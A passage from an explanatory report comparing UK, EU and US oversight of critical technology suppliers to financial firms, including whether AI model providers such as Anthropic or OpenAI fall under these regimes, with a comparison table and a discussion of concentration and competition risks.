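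The regulators can demand information, investigate, and order a supplier in writing to do something or stop doing it. They can also censure a supplier publicly or bar it from serving financial firms. They would find it hard to bar a supplier that many banks rely on, because doing so would cause the kind of outage they want to prevent.

It is too early to judge whether the regime works. The first designated companies had to submit their self-assessments by mid-October 2026, but they have until July 2027 to run their first disruption tests.

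### The nine designated suppliers

Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle came under UK oversight on July 13, 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Stanciuc reports in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (2026) that the Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organizations rely on these four companies for their infrastructure. That figure doesn't measure how much of its work each organization has moved to the cloud.

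On November 17 the Treasury also designated BlackRock, whose Aladdin software helps financial institutions manage investments, along with Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as critical third parties (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). No later designations were publicly known in early December.

None of the nine companies the Treasury has designated mainly sells AI models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds, but the oversight covers only services whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury designates companies rather than individual services, so its list does not show whether hosted models are covered.

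A model developer could still come under some scrutiny as a designated company's subcontractor. The designated company must take reasonable steps to ensure that subcontractors essential to a critical service cooperate and give the regulators relevant information. If many banks used Claude through Amazon's cloud, and the regulators treated that service as critical, Anthropic might have to supply information about its part. This subcontractor rule would not apply if the banks bought Claude directly from Anthropic.

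A parliamentary committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability. She added that firms did not yet appear to be using generative AI or agents in ways that endangered the financial system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. By early December the Treasury had designated cloud providers but no company that mainly sells AI models.

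The cloud designations took so long that they suggest AI could outpace the process. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could endanger financial stability without more direct oversight, and the first designations came five years later. Much of that time was spent passing a law and writing rules, which the Treasury would not have to do again for an AI company.

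### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 the supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers. None of the 19 companies on it mainly sells AI models. Five of the UK's nine critical suppliers (the four cloud companies and Bloomberg) belong to groups on the EU list.

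The EU supervisor in charge of a critical supplier can inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to make them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, whoever uses them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

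A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how developers can comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It asks them to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Anthropic already describes its own security in similar terms, but excludes some insiders. The Act's rules for these models do little to protect the prompts a bank sends. EU data protection law covers personal information in prompts, but a company's unpublished takeover plan may contain none.

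### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or alteration by outsiders or their own staff. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but unauthorized access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a spy stole a developer's weights and no one was hurt as a result, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision.

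The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US banking agencies examine some outside services as if the bank performed them itself. Suppliers covered by the law must promptly tell their bank customers about incidents likely to seriously disrupt a service for four hours or more. The law lists clerical tasks such as bookkeeping, so it is debatable whether it covers a rented general-purpose model. The agencies' 2023 guidance also tells banks to consider their suppliers' subcontractors. The United States has no public list of critical suppliers like those in the UK and EU.

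The table compares what each set of rules covers. The first two rows describe the duties of designated suppliers, so they would apply to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic only if it were designated.

| Rules | Weights | Logs | Insiders | Outages | Indirect dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Only if a theft endangers a critical service or customers' data | Yes, for financial firms' data | Yes | Yes | Yes, for essential subcontractors |
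| EU DORA | Not specifically | Yes, for financial firms' data | Through general security duties | Yes | Yes, through contract registers |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Not specifically | Yes, mainly to protect the model | Only if they seriously disrupt critical infrastructure | Slightly, since developers must give technical information to companies that build on their models |
| California SB 53 | Yes, if unreleased | No | Yes, to protect the weights | No | No |
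| US banking agencies | No | Yes, through duties to protect bank data | Through examinations | Yes, for covered services | Through guidance to banks |

AI laws protect model weights, and financial regulation protects logs and continuity of service. Neither gives a hospital or law firm much help if its model provider has an outage.

### Measurements and scenarios

Official warnings about shared AI suppliers combine a few measurements with much reasoning about what could happen. The Bank and FCA's 2026 survey measured how many important AI systems come from outside suppliers. DORA may provide better evidence about failures, because it requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. EU supervisors have published the first annual overview of those reports, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Unlike a collection of famous breaches, several years of these reports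 could show how often shared suppliers fail.

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the EU's financial system. In December 2025, its scientific committee published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, which examines how features of AI could worsen familiar causes of financial crises. These features include concentration among suppliers, similar models, speed and excessive trust. For example, firms using similar models might sell the same assets at once. The report reasons mostly from scenarios, and it explains why such a crisis is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

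The committee proposed a review of competition and consumer protection policy, changes to banks' capital and liquidity requirements, and labels on financial products that use AI. It also wanted AI providers and users to bear more of the losses they cause. That would address the problem in the $30 million example, since a provider that had to pay for its customers' losses would have its own reason to improve security, though only up to the amount it could pay.

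In its November 2026 stability report, the Bank of England judged that advances in AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. This warning was stronger than Breeden's in April and drew on recent incidents, but it reflected a committee's judgment rather than a measured rise in losses. The Bank is also running scenario analyses and working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents to learn when they might all buy or sell together.

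### Does oversight favor large suppliers or make customers complacent?

Rules can entrench large companies because compliance has fixed costs. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 5%. UK Finance (2024), which represents banks, warned that detailed requirements could stifle innovation and create difficulties for firms operating in several countries. But it broadly supported disruption tests and efforts to show that customers could replace a service.

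The UK regime avoids much of this problem by excluding most small suppliers. It could still favor designated companies if banks treated designation as a mark of quality. Rachel Blake, then the minister responsible, told MPs in July that designation implied no judgment about a service's quality, security or reliability, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers.

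Banks may check suppliers less carefully when regulators also oversee them. Most firms in the 2026 survey already relied on vendors' assurances for AI systems they had bought, and busy purchasing departments may assume that regulators have checked the rest. But designated suppliers must give customers enough information to manage their risks, which could improve banks' own checks.

### Supervising a foreign provider

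OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so European regulators depend partly on cooperation. The UK rules apply to a critical service wherever the supplier runs it, and require the supplier to have a UK address for legal documents but not a UK subsidiary. The EU is stricter, allowing its financial firms to use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. UK and EU supervisors have also signed an agreement to cooperate, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

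A regulator can question and penalize a local subsidiary, but the engineers, model weights and final decisions may remain in California. A British regulator also cannot overrule the US government. A UK designation would not have kept Claude Fable 5 available to British banks after the US export-control order of June 2026, although it would have required Anthropic to plan for an orderly end to critical services.

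In October 2026 the UK government sought wider powers through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government wants to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and will give details after consulting industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions, and that Parliament would have little time to examine it.

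Smith also argues that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation already delays them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher EU figure fits her argument because the EU has stricter AI rules. But companies may also launch first in their largest market for commercial reasons. Delays can weaken security if defenders need a new model to find flaws that attackers can already find.

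### Would more competition help?

More providers would reduce the number of customers that one break-in could reach, but new providers might be easier to break into. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each lose 1 unit if their provider is broken into. With three equal providers, each with a 2% chance of a break-in per year, the expected yearly loss is 20 units and the standard deviation is 81. With six equal providers at 3% each, the expected loss rises to 30 and the standard deviation falls to 70. A regulator worried about the worst years might prefer six providers, but each customer's yearly risk would rise from 2% to 3%.

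The UK regulators accept that concentration can sometimes make firms more resilient. They consider concentration most dangerous when customers cannot easily replace the service or when the firms that use it are important to the whole system. Competition policy could therefore focus on making it easier to switch, for example with common formats for connectors and notice periods long enough to test a replacement. That would reduce the damage from an outage without requiring many new companies to protect banks' files. Wraight reports that the trade association techUK also argues that a country's technological sovereignty depends on control and choice.

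Easier switching does less to protect confidentiality. A bank that leaves a provider after a break-in protects its future loan files but cannot recover the ones that thieves have copied. New providers would also do little to reduce the risk of a shared failure if they rent servers from the same cloud companies.
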